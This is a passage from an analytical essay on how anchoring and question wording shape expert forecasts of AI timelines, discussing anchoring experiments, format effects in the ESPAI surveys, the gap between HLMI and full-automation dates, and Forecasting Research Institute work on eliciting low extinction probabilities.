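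Trying to identify experts whom anchors barely affect, so as to give their forecasts more weight, looks unpromising. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that researchers can't yet measure a person's susceptibility reliably. This is compatible with a robust effect in groups, because an experimenter can compare two group medians but can't observe the answer that one person would have given without the anchor. A forecaster who seems unmoved by an anchor may already have had an estimate close to it. Unreliable measurement also weakens any finding that susceptibility is unrelated to personality or skill, because a noisy measure would hide such a relationship.

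### Predictions of events and of working time

The mobile-game experiment mentioned earlier, which produced the anchoring index of 0.61, is closer to forecasting than any trivia quiz. Its 549 players predicted things such as the weather, share prices and flight times, and they played for points and prizes without knowing that they were in an experiment. Each question came with one hint that everyone saw and a second that players could unlock. The second hint gave either the lowest or the highest value of some previous outcome, chosen at random. Players shown the low value and players shown the high value made clearly different predictions on 41 of the 42 questions, and the difference on the other question was borderline.

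In another 12 questions, the experimenters replaced the past value with an invented prediction by a member of the game's team. These predictions moved the players' estimates further than the factual hints did, and the players who saw them also agreed with each other more. If AI experts respond the same way, a published forecast could be a stronger anchor than a statistic. But the players had good reason to think that a team member had relevant knowledge, and they couldn't find out that the prediction was made up, so the result doesn't show that they trusted it too much.

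The anchor didn't affect players with a good record before the experiment significantly less than those with a poor one, or regular players significantly less than casual ones. The experimenters had too little history to measure anyone's accuracy on a particular type of question, so they used an overall average, which makes this a fairly crude test of whether skilled forecasters resist anchors.

In Lorko and colleagues' own experiment, people estimated how long they would take to judge 400 inequalities between two-digit numbers correctly, did the task, and then repeated both steps twice more. Before the first estimate only, the experimenters gave two of the three groups an anchor by asking whether the task would take more or less than a certain time, which was short for one group and long for the other. Accurate estimates earned up to 4.50 Australian dollars, minus five cents for every second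 of error. Participants were not told how long they had taken.

Both anchors had a strong effect. It shrank slightly over the three rounds but remained statistically significant, except for the low anchor in the third round. The anchors also influenced people's estimates afterwards of how long the task had taken. People had just done the task, and had done it twice by the final estimate, but without feedback this experience wasn't enough to correct them. A simple average of how long earlier tasks had taken predicted better than the people did.

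Lorko and colleagues also report "self-anchoring" in the group that saw no anchor, meaning that later estimates stayed close to each person's first one. If this is a real anchoring effect, a careless first date could affect experts' answers for years in any survey that asks the same people repeatedly. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the external anchors, because nobody assigned the first estimates at random. Someone who believes that she works slowly will give high estimates every time without being anchored on anything. The groups with external anchors provide a better argument for self-anchoring, because chance determined which way their first estimates moved, and their later estimates stayed displaced in the same direction. But the original anchor could have caused this directly rather than through the first estimate.

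### Effects on more than the best guess

If people adjust from an anchor only to the edge of the range they find plausible, the anchor should never move their estimates past it. Someone who would have said 4 million without an anchor might say 15 million after considering 20 million, but not 25 million. A LessWrong user called prase tested this on the forum's readers and reported the results in *an anchoring experiment results*. He asked for the population of the Central African Republic, with an anchor of 20 million (the true figure was about 4.4 million), and the height of Sweden's highest mountain, with an anchor of 3,500 metres. He compared how many people gave answers above the anchor when they had seen it first and when they had not.

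The result seemed to favour the idea that an anchor shifts a person's whole range of belief, so that some people end up on the other side of the anchor. If so, asking "Will HLMI come before or after 2035?" in an AI survey would affect the proportion of people who answer "before", as well as any date they give next. But each group had only 16 to 36 people, who volunteered in a comment thread without proper random assignment and could see each other's answers. Several readers pointed out these problems, and prase agreed.

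Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, studied ranges of belief with a much stronger design, which they registered in advance. They asked 732 Americans what four-star hotels in central Rome charged for a double room on a Saturday in February 2023. Four of the five groups first said whether the average was higher or lower than an anchor of either $134 or $546, the lowest and highest prices on that date. Two of these groups then estimated the average, and the other two drew a histogram of the prices with 16 bars covering $0 to $799. The fifth group drew the histogram without seeing an anchor. Everyone could earn more by being accurate.

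| | After $134 | After $546 | Gap between means | Anchoring index (medians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the single estimates | $292 | $481 | $189 | 0.53 |
| Mean implied by the histograms | $339 | $418 | $80 | 0.16 |

Drawing a histogram cut the gap between the means by 58%. Holm and colleagues had expected a reduction, partly because a histogram resembles the anchor less than a single price does. But the histogram may also have introduced its own anchor. Everyone who drew one saw a scale with its midpoint near $400, and the averages in both histogram groups were closer to that midpoint than the corresponding single estimates were. Since no group started by giving a single estimate without an anchor, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the reduction came from the scale. Asking for a full distribution in AI surveys might therefore reduce anchoring, or it might partly replace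 one anchor with another that all respondents share.

The anchors also changed the shape of the histograms. The average standard deviation was $151 without an anchor, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one. Holm and colleagues had planned to test a different measure, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which fell only after the high anchor. Skewness measures how far a distribution stretches out on one side. Unanchored histograms had a tail of expensive rooms and a skewness of 0.36, which fell to 0.05 after the high anchor of $546. Skewness was 0.48 after the low anchor, but the difference from the unanchored histograms could easily be chance.

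Experts' beliefs about HLMI usually have a tail of late dates too. If a late anchor affected these beliefs the way the $546 anchor affected beliefs about hotel prices, it would move the middle of the distribution later and make the tail less pronounced. The date by which an expert thinks HLMI is 90% likely might then move less than the date for 50%.

The narrower histograms don't show that an anchor makes people more confident, although it might. The participants were describing how hotel prices in Rome vary, whereas an expert's distribution over HLMI's single arrival date describes her own uncertainty. A person can be sure that hotel prices vary widely, and participants' stated uncertainty about their answers had no significant relationship with the width of their histograms.

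### How far and how long an anchor reaches

*Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* uses anchoring to study how beliefs affect decisions. Suppose that researchers want to know whether people give more to charity when they think that others give more. They ask a random half of the participants whether the average household gives more or less than a high amount, ask the other half the same question with a low amount, and then measure everyone's beliefs and donations. If the high anchor raises the believed average by $100 and donations by $5, then each extra dollar that people think others give raises their own giving by 5 cents. This assumes that the anchor affects donations only through that belief.

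The eight experiments had 3,299 participants and covered economic expectations as well as donations. The anchoring effects were largely specific to the quantity in the question and lasted several days. In a follow-up that began five days after one round, 895 participants answered again. An effect that lasts this long is hard to explain as a brief distortion of the response scale, but it needn't mean that the anchor was still influencing people's judgments. Some may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

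Other evidence suggests that an anchor for one question can also shift answers to related questions. In *Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs* (Lergetporer, Rittmannsberger and colleagues, 2025), a representative sample of 3,942 German adults estimated annual government spending in several areas. Randomly assigned groups first learned the true figure for one area: €27 billion for defence, €95 billion for education or €227 billion for social security. A control group saw no figure and on average put education at about €25 billion and social security at €55 billion. People who saw the education figure gave higher estimates than the control group for all the other areas, and those who saw the social security figure gave even higher ones.

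These anchors were informative, and people correctly concluded that governments spend more than they had thought. But they applied that conclusion too widely. The higher figures improved estimates for the large budgets but led people to overestimate the small ones, so the total error rose.

Differences in design can explain the different results. The German respondents estimated similar quantities in the same unit and on the same screen, with a true figure beside them. The ABCD experiments used an uninformative number and looked for effects on less closely related beliefs. An AI survey that asks for the dates of successive milestones is more like the German survey. If it supplied a date or a benchmark result for one milestone, the answers for the others would probably move as well.

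Lergetporer and colleagues found that the anchors mostly left people's rankings of the spending areas unchanged, even when their estimates had moved a long way. A survey team therefore couldn't detect an anchor by checking whether experts put AI milestones in a sensible order. The order would also be safer to rely on than the dates.

### What carries over to AI experts

AI experts make forecasts under the conditions that produced the largest effects in these experiments. They are very uncertain, they answer with a number, and in some question formats they have to consider someone else's number before giving their own. Holm and colleagues' two indexes give a rough idea of how far anchoring might move their dates. If one group of experts first considered 2035 and another first considered 2060, an index of 0.53 would put their median dates 13 years apart, and an index of 0.16 would put them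 4 years apart. The bias could therefore be important or minor, and we can't tell from these experiments where in that range AI dates would fall.

The lack of feedback on HLMI dates could make anchoring worse, since Lorko and colleagues' results suggest that the effect can persist as long as nobody corrects it. Researchers also can't pay experts for accuracy on such a question in any normal way, though the mixed evidence on incentives means this may not matter much.

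Researchers can measure anchoring in forecasts without knowing the true answer, because an anchoring index compares two groups with each other. But without that answer, they can't show that an anchor made a forecast less accurate. In Holm and colleagues' experiment, the low anchor improved people's histograms, because the true average was $279.50 and unanchored people had guessed too high. A survey question that happened to pull experts towards the right date would also improve their forecasts, and no one could tell at the time.

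Strong prior views should reduce anchoring. Experts who have already settled on a date resemble Americans judging facts about the United States, except that the experts' answer may be wrong. But in any survey that recruits people based on their technical papers, a large share of the experts may not have settled on a date.

Finally, most of these experiments gave each person one anchor, often a deliberately extreme one, while a fixed-years question gives three time spans at once. For an expert who expects HLMI in about 27 years, two of them (10 and 20 years) are too short and the third (50 years) is too long. Experiments with a single anchor can't show whether the effects of the three spans partly cancel out or the first matters most because the expert reads it first.

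## Surveys of AI researchers that varied the wording of the question

No published study appears to have shown each AI expert a randomly drawn year before asking when HLMI will arrive, so how far an arbitrary number would move their forecasts is unknown. Testing this would add one short question to surveys that thousands of researchers already answer. The closest test so far is probably the reordered question in LessWrong's 2011 survey, which neither sampled experts nor used random assignment.

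However, every ESPAI round and a separate 2019 survey have compared formats by splitting respondents between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. If respondents are assigned at random, any systematic difference between the answers is a framing effect, but it is much harder to tell whether the numbers in the questions cause it.

### The difference between the formats, 2016 to 2024

In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues found that the format affected the answers to every prediction question they asked, as it had in their pilot studies. They ran a regression on the time until each respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance, controlling for gender, seniority, citations and region. The fixed-probabilities format shortened this time by about 29% (the coefficient was −0.34 on a logarithmic scale, and $e^{-0.34} \approx 0.71$). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to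 49%. Where respondents had studied had a larger effect. Those who took their first degree in North America gave estimates almost three times as long as those who took it in Asia.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late-2019 survey that put similar questions to a new sample of machine-learning researchers. Its definition was looser than the ESPAI's, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Among the 289 researchers who gave usable forecasts for this milestone, the fixed-probabilities format produced timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-years format did. In a model that included both demographic characteristics and features of the survey, the format was the only significant predictor.

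The fixed-years questions again gave later dates in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for HLMI was 2040 (17 years away) among respondents asked fixed-probabilities questions and 2057 (34 years away) among those asked fixed-years questions. Both groups were drawn from the same conferences and answered in the same month.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. An article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the combined dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. It doesn't give separate dates for the two formats, so readers can't tell from it whether the ratio between them is still about two.

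The direction of the effect has stayed the same since 2016. The ratio was 1.4 in 2016 and 2 or more later, but this is weak evidence that the effect has grown, because the interval for 2016 extends almost to 2 and the three figures come from different definitions and calculations. The effect is not limited to AI. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that forecasting researchers had already documented differences between the two formats, though that earlier work gave no clear guidance on which one is more accurate.

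### The raw answers from 2023

The figures of 17 and 34 years come from curves that the survey team fitted to people's answers and then averaged. Conceivably the fitting could have created the difference. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and published the answers as respondents typed them. These are the medians:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
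|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The top three rows come from the fixed-probabilities format and the bottom three from the fixed-years format. In the fixed-probabilities format, the 10% point for HLMI is 5 years away and the 50% point is 20 years away. In the fixed-years format, they are 10 and 40 years away, twice as far even before any curve is fitted.

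The median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years match those of the imaginary respondent in the earlier gamma curve example. On that curve, the chance of HLMI is about 24% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 81% within 40. The median answers to the fixed-years questions were lower, at 10%, 30% and 50%, and the gap widened from 14 percentage points at 10 years to about 31 at 40 years. This comparison is only rough, because a set of three medians needn't match any one person's answers.

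The factor came out at exactly two partly by luck. People mostly answer with round numbers, so the medians tend to jump from one round number to another. If slightly more people had written 15 instead of 20, the factor at the 50% point could have been 2.7. But the averaged curves, on which rounding has little effect, also differ by a factor of two.

Nearer milestones show the same pattern. Adamczewski examines the automation of retail sales work, to which the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. About 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents gave an earlier date for a 50% chance. The difference for FAOL is smaller, at least where the two formats can be compared directly. The 10% point is 40 years away in one format and 50 in the other, a factor of 1.25.

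### What might cause the difference

The years in the question are the obvious candidates for anchors. For HLMI, these were 10, 20 and 40 years, according to AI Impacts. If each span pulled a respondent's expected date towards itself, someone who expects HLMI in about 20 years would lean earlier when asked about the next 10 years and later when asked about the next 40. Compared with the curve, her probability for 10 years should rise from 24% and her probability for 40 years should fall from 81%. The actual answer for 40 years was much lower than the curve, but the answers for 10 and 20 years were also lower, although anchoring should have raised the first and left the second about the same.

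Respondents might instead look at all three spans together and move their estimates towards the longest. To raise an estimate from 17 years to 34, the 40-year span would need a weight of (34 − 17)/(40 − 17), or about 0.74. Jacowitz and Kahneman's students gave some anchors that much weight when they answered trivia questions, but the average was 0.49. It would be surprising if AI researchers, who have at least some relevant knowledge, gave a round number more weight than the students gave most of their anchors.

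The answers about FAOL are even harder to explain this way. The fixed-years format asked about spans of 10, 20 and 50 years, all shorter than the 70 years to the median 50% date in the fixed-probabilities format. A pull towards any of these spans should have made the fixed-years answers earlier, but they were later. A straight line between the fixed-probabilities medians gives about a 23% chance of FAOL within 50 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave 10%.

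Anchoring on the spans could still explain part of the difference. If some other cause delays the dates for both milestones, and the spans also pull HLMI later and FAOL earlier, the two formats should differ more for HLMI than for FAOL. They do, by a factor of 2 compared with 1.25. However, this argument depends on a few medians, all round numbers.

Anchoring on the percentages in the question can't explain why this format gives earlier dates. A respondent who has just read "10%, 50% and 90%" might carry those numbers over into her answer in years, but the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years, all well below the percentages beside them. A pull towards the percentages would have made these answers too high, and so the dates too late.

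The probabilities might instead work as a hint. Asking when the chance of HLMI will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will. A respondent who thinks HLMI may never be feasible has no natural answer, and some apparently entered enormous numbers. The mean answer to the 90% question was about 457,000 years. Other doubters might accept the suggestion and name a year within the century, whereas in the fixed-years format they could have expressed the same doubts by giving low probabilities throughout. This fits the direction of the difference between the formats, and it would be inference from the question, not anchoring on an irrelevant number. However, the suggestion should have the least effect at 10%, since few people would doubt that the chance will get that high, yet for HLMI the formats differ by the same factor at 10% as at 50%.

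Reluctance to give extreme probabilities doesn't explain much either. People who avoid 0% and 100% should give higher chances for short spans, but the answers for 10 years were too low. Respondents also weren't especially reluctant. At least half of those who answered the fixed-years questions on FAOL gave it a 0% chance within 10 years, and more than a quarter gave a 100% chance that retail work would be automatable by 2073.

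Another possibility is that the two questions lead people to think about different things. "When will it be 50% likely?" more or less presupposes that HLMI will arrive, so a respondent may look for a route that leads there. "How likely is it within 20 years?" may lead her to picture the world in 20 years and consider what could still be missing. This would again be selective recall, triggered by the form of the question instead of by a number. The explanation fits the results for both near and distant milestones. But if the fixed-years question had produced earlier dates, the opposite explanation would have fit almost as easily, so the fit is weak evidence without an independent measure of what people thought about. A survey team could get one by asking respondents to write down their reasons.

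Respondents may also anchor on zero, where both answer scales start, even though the question doesn't state it. Someone asked for a number of years may start from the present and work forwards, while someone asked for a probability may start from 0% and work upwards. If both stop too soon, the first gives a date that is too early and the second gives a probability that is too low, which implies a date that is too late. The formats would then differ in the direction that the surveys found, whether the milestone was near or far.

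Insufficient adjustment could also explain the size of the difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher's considered view is that the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90% in 7, 28 and 70 years. If her answers in years fall a little under 30% short of that view, they match the actual medians of 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve through her view implies chances of about 16%, 36% and 66% within 10, 20 and 40 years. If her answers in probabilities fall a quarter short of those, they are 12%, 27% and 50%, close to the actual medians of 10%, 30% and 50%. The match is less impressive than it looks, because it took five adjustable numbers (the three years and the two shortfalls) to fit six medians. But people do seem to adjust too little from starting points they supply themselves, and the evidence for insufficient adjustment is strongest in such cases.

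A survey could easily test this explanation. Half of the fixed-years respondents would give the chance that HLMI will *not* be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. If people work upwards from 0% and stop too soon, they will understate that chance, and their dates for HLMI will be earlier than those from the usual wording. If they are instead anchored on the 40-year span, reversing the question should make no difference.

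### Why the split cannot separate these causes

Changing the question format alters several things at once. Respondents who are given years answer in percentages and can doubt that the milestone will ever arrive, while those who are given percentages answer in years and have to name a date. Random assignment shows that the format as a whole affects the answers, but it can't show which part of the format is responsible.

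Within each format, everyone who answered a given question considered the same numbers, so there were no high-anchor and low-anchor groups to compare, and an anchoring index can't be calculated. A small change would create such groups. One random half of the fixed-years respondents could get spans of 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half 20, 40 and 80. Both halves would estimate the chances for 20 and 40 years, and their estimates should agree if the other spans have no effect. In the fixed-probabilities format, some people could get 25%, 50% and 75% instead of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the survey team could compare the dates for 50%.

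The spans have varied a little, but never in a way that isolates their effect. Zhang and colleagues used 10, 20 and 50 years for their new sample, and 10, 20 and 40 for a small group of people who had already taken part in 2016. The combined 50% date was 2060 in the new sample and 2076 in the returning group, so the group with the shorter third span gave the later date. This is not good evidence against anchoring on the spans, because the groups differed in other ways. The returning group was made up of different people, who answered about the ESPAI's stricter definition and were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. The combined dates also include answers from people who got fixed-probabilities questions and never saw a span. In the 2023 ESPAI, the third span was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, so any effect of the extra ten years can't be separated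 from the effect of the different milestones.

It isn't clear which time spans respondents to the 2016 survey saw. Grace and colleagues list 10, 25 and 50 years, while Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 survey, list 10, 20 and 40. If the researchers had thought of the spans as potential anchors, they probably would have made clear which ones were used.

The 2022 and 2023 rounds gave each respondent a single format. This keeps the comparison between groups clean, but no one answered both versions of a question. So we don't know whether an expert who gave 20 years in one format would notice that her 30% in the other was inconsistent, or which answer she would keep if someone pointed it out.

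The 2016 survey data may allow a partial test of whether experts who have already settled on a date are less affected by the question's format. A third of respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive, while 39% had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". If the format matters because people make up an answer on the spot, the difference between formats should be larger in the first group. If the difference is just as large among people who have thought about the date a lot, then either they hadn't settled on one, or having settled on one doesn't reduce the effect.

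### The gap between tasks and occupations

Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) differ much more than forecasts made in different question formats. The combined 50% dates below come from Grace and colleagues for the first three rounds and from Portfolio for 2024.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
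| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2023 respondents put nearly seventy years between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor (FAOL), when they can do the same for every occupation. The two should arrive together, or HLMI only shortly before FAOL, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task. Neither the curve fitting nor the choice of question format created the gap, since the raw medians show a large one in both formats. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median was 20 for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, the medians were 30% and 2%.

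Anchoring on earlier answers is one possible cause. People asked about HLMI got the question directly, while people asked about FAOL had already estimated automation dates for four preset occupations and for one they had named as likely to be among the last automated.

The four set occupations probably didn't push the FAOL dates so far into the future. In 2016, respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027, do retail work by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053, all much earlier than their date for FAOL. As anchors, these dates would have made the FAOL estimates earlier. AI research was the exception, with median answers of 80 to 124 years depending on the respondent's region.

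The date respondents gave for the last occupation is a more plausible anchor. It comes immediately before the FAOL question and is on the same scale, and respondents chose the occupation because it seemed hard to automate. They often named occupations close to their own work. The largest category in 2023 was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

But respondents have a good reason to use their earlier answer. All occupations are automatable only once the last one is, so a respondent who has just said that mathematicians' work won't be automatable for 90 years must, to be consistent, give at least 90 years for FAOL. Her earlier answer is an informative anchor because it sets a lower limit. The earlier question may also have improved her forecast by making her think about the hardest case. Perhaps the people asked about HLMI made the error, because nothing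 prompted them to consider which task would be automated last. The gap doesn't show which of the two dates is biased, or whether both are.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, and list several other possibilities. Only the HLMI questions included the instruction to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so people may have allowed for wars or economic collapse when they dated FAOL. That could add some years, but hardly seventy unless researchers thought a severe and lasting disruption quite likely. Some respondents may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. Others may have estimated when employers would replace their staff, even though they were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption.

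The pattern of individual answers gives some support to differences in interpretation as an explanation. When Adamczewski plotted the fitted probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster of people near 0% and another near 100%, with no such split for HLMI. The split would make sense if some people were thinking about what machines will be able to do and others about a world with no human workers. An anchor that everybody shares should instead pull the whole group in the same direction. But the respondents didn't all share an anchor, because each of them supplied their own last occupation. Someone who named an occupation she thought could never be automated would naturally end up in the cluster near 0%.

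So far the ESPAI has changed the definition, the instruction and the preceding questions together. A survey could separate their effects by changing one at a time. Some respondents would estimate when FAOL will happen without first answering questions about occupations, and others would get the instruction about disruption before both milestones. A third group would name the hardest task before estimating a date for HLMI. If this group's dates moved most of the way towards those for FAOL, question order would be the main cause of the gap.

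Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extended that rate into the future. This question mentions no future date or probability. The median projection in the 2023 round was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The projection concerns a single area of AI, which should reach human level sooner than all areas together, so it is not an unanchored forecast for AI as a whole. It also assumes a steady rate of progress, although 60% of respondents thought that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

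### How the formats combine into one date

The survey team gets a single date by averaging the two formats' probabilities with equal weight. The raw medians for HLMI show roughly how this works. The chance within 20 years is 50% in the fixed-probabilities format and 30% in the fixed-years format, which averages to 40%. Within 40 years it is about 81% on the curve through the fixed-probabilities medians and 50% in the fixed-years format, which averages to about 65%. If the average rises in a straight line between these points, it reaches 50% after about 28 years. That is a little nearer to 20 than to 40 because the probability rises faster in the format with the earlier dates. The full calculation averages all the respondents' curves in the same way and combines the two formats' 17 and 34 years into 24 years, which gives 2047.

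The headline date therefore depends on how the two types of question are weighted. The fixed-probabilities questions alone would have given 2040, and the fixed-years questions alone 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year difference between the combined HLMI dates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The change between those two rounds is more trustworthy than either date, because both rounds used both formats and weighted them equally. A bias that stays the same from one round to the next will distort both dates but leave the change between them more or less intact. Even the 34 years from the fixed-years respondents in 2023 was less than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. Grace and colleagues also compared the rounds using only the fixed-probabilities answers, and the fall was still statistically significant.

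Weighting the two formats equally is sensible when the cause of the gap is unknown, but it is right only if they err in opposite directions by similar amounts. That would be true if people start from zero on both scales and adjust too little, in which case experts' actual beliefs lie somewhere between the two results. If instead the 40-year span pushes the fixed-years answers later and nothing distorts the others, the better date is 2040. If the mention of 90% leads doubters to name a date they don't believe in, 2057 is closer. An experiment that identified the cause could therefore move the headline date seven years earlier or ten years later.

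Adamczewski also pools HLMI with FAOL, because he considers them two wordings of nearly the same question. He gives them equal weight and uses the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He has moderate confidence that pooling the milestones improves the estimate, but very low confidence that using the median does.

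Adamczewski's case for pooling rests partly on what readers do when they are given two dates. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for at least one of the milestones; six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. The earlier date has in practice become the survey's result, though no one has argued that its wording is better. But a pooled date is useful only if the two questions concern the same event. If respondents took FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced everybody, then the pooled date of 2073 does not correspond to any single event. Adamczewski answers that previous analyses already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should want those reported separately too.

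Reporting 2040 and 2057 side by side is worthwhile in any case, because it helps readers judge the estimate's reliability better than 2047 alone would. Adamczewski prefers not to reduce the results to a single year, and recommends giving at least two points on the curve along with the range of individual views. In his pooled data, the middle half of experts gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. Some of that spread arises because people were asked different questions, and he concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter undefined or unstable instead of divided.

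## Studies that showed forecasters an example, a baseline or a scenario

Survey designers sometimes add examples to explain an unusual answer format, quote the current value of a benchmark, or describe what slow and fast progress would look like. This material helps respondents understand what they are estimating, but it can also change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and surveys experts about AI, has run into this problem several times. In one case, the answers shifted far more than they ever have between the ESPAI's question formats.

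### Rare events and the risk of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the risks of global catastrophe, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). For comparison, the researchers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 5%.

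They then questioned people from the same sample of graduates in a different way. A follow-up survey gave ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning at some point in one's life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents filled in a value for X so that there was a "1-in-X" chance of each risk. Their medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude:

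| Risk by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Asking people a second time can't plausibly explain a change this large. But the examples and the answer format changed together, so either could be responsible. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" as a percentage will probably write 1 or 5, because few people think in fractions of a percent. When the answer is given as odds, one in a million comes to mind as easily as one in twenty.

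If the examples caused most of the change, they probably didn't do it simply by pulling answers towards themselves. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, the example of a newborn becoming president is 5.7 steps below 5%, and the median fell by 5.9. Unless another example was rarer, the median went past the lowest anchor. A respondent may have decided that extinction is less likely than a given baby becoming president and then picked a somewhat larger X. That would be insufficient adjustment from the example, but it would also mean that she thought the risk was tiny all along and that her percentage was the more distorted answer.

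Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One expected the format to matter even with very few examples, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections. Another suspected that the long list of rare events mattered more and proposed an experiment to test this. One group would see the lightning and president examples as percentages, and another would see only fairly common events as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). A full test needs four groups, with and without rare examples in each format. The institute has results for only two, percentages without examples and odds with them, so the examples could account for almost none or almost all of the difference of six orders of magnitude.

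It is also unclear whether experts' estimates would change as much. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought they would change less because most experts already had views on the subject, and that superforecasters were less likely to be misled by a switch from percentages to odds. That seems right, but the estimates could still change a lot. The expert median for extinction caused by AI was 3%. If the odds format lowered it by four orders of magnitude instead of six, it would be about 1 in 330,000.

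For AI timelines, the main limitation is that the question was about a risk, not a date. A researcher who expects HLMI in 20 years would have to name a date 15 million years away to raise her answer by a factor of 750,000. Probabilities near 50% can't change much either, since people can express them easily in both formats. A similar effect is more likely among the low probabilities in fixed-years questions. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent gave FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 50. If only the 2% fell to almost zero, the fitted curve would hardly change, because the drop would be just two percentage points. If the 10% fell to almost zero as well, the 50% date would be much later.

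### Does 5% mean 5%?

This experiment is relevant to the ESPAI, which Katja Grace leads, because its respondents also give a median of 5% on most questions about AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace considers whether they might mean a much smaller number and concludes that this is unlikely.

One of her arguments is that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. The college graduates' answers are hard to reconcile with this. At least half of them gave 5% or more when asked for a percentage, and at least half of the follow-up answers were 1 in 15 million or lower, which rounds to 0%. In principle the two halves could be different people, if everyone below the first median changed their answer and everyone above it kept theirs. Such a clean split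 would be odd, though, so quite a few people probably wrote 5% or more and later something minuscule.

Grace also points to the researchers who answered 10% or 50%, who presumably didn't mean minuscule numbers. She thinks it would be strange if the true distribution had many answers above 10% but few around 5%. This is convincing for the high answers but less so for the 5% answers, because opinion could divide into people who take the risk seriously and people who all but dismiss it, roughly as the answers about FAOL did.

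She argues that if thinking about rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines should give lower numbers, since they would have had time to make such comparisons. Their numbers are similar to other people's or somewhat higher, which counts against the idea that 5% is just what people say when they haven't thought about the question.

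However, the comparison has two weaknesses as a test of the format. The researchers who had thought more still answered in percentages, so if that format inflates answers as people write them down, it would have inflated theirs too. Also, people who think AI is dangerous have more reason to think about its effects, which would raise the thoughtful group's numbers and could hide a fall caused by the thinking itself. Asking a random half of the next ESPAI's respondents for odds instead of percentages would be far more informative.

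Grace has stronger support for her claims that researchers have observed the effect only once, to her knowledge, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. No replication seems to have appeared since. The institute's employee mentioned in 2023 that a project on forecasting low probabilities was under way. A year later, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

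### Three scenarios for 2030

The institute's repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has led to a similar dispute, about descriptions of scenarios rather than numbers. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's forecast was 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves about 49% for moderate.

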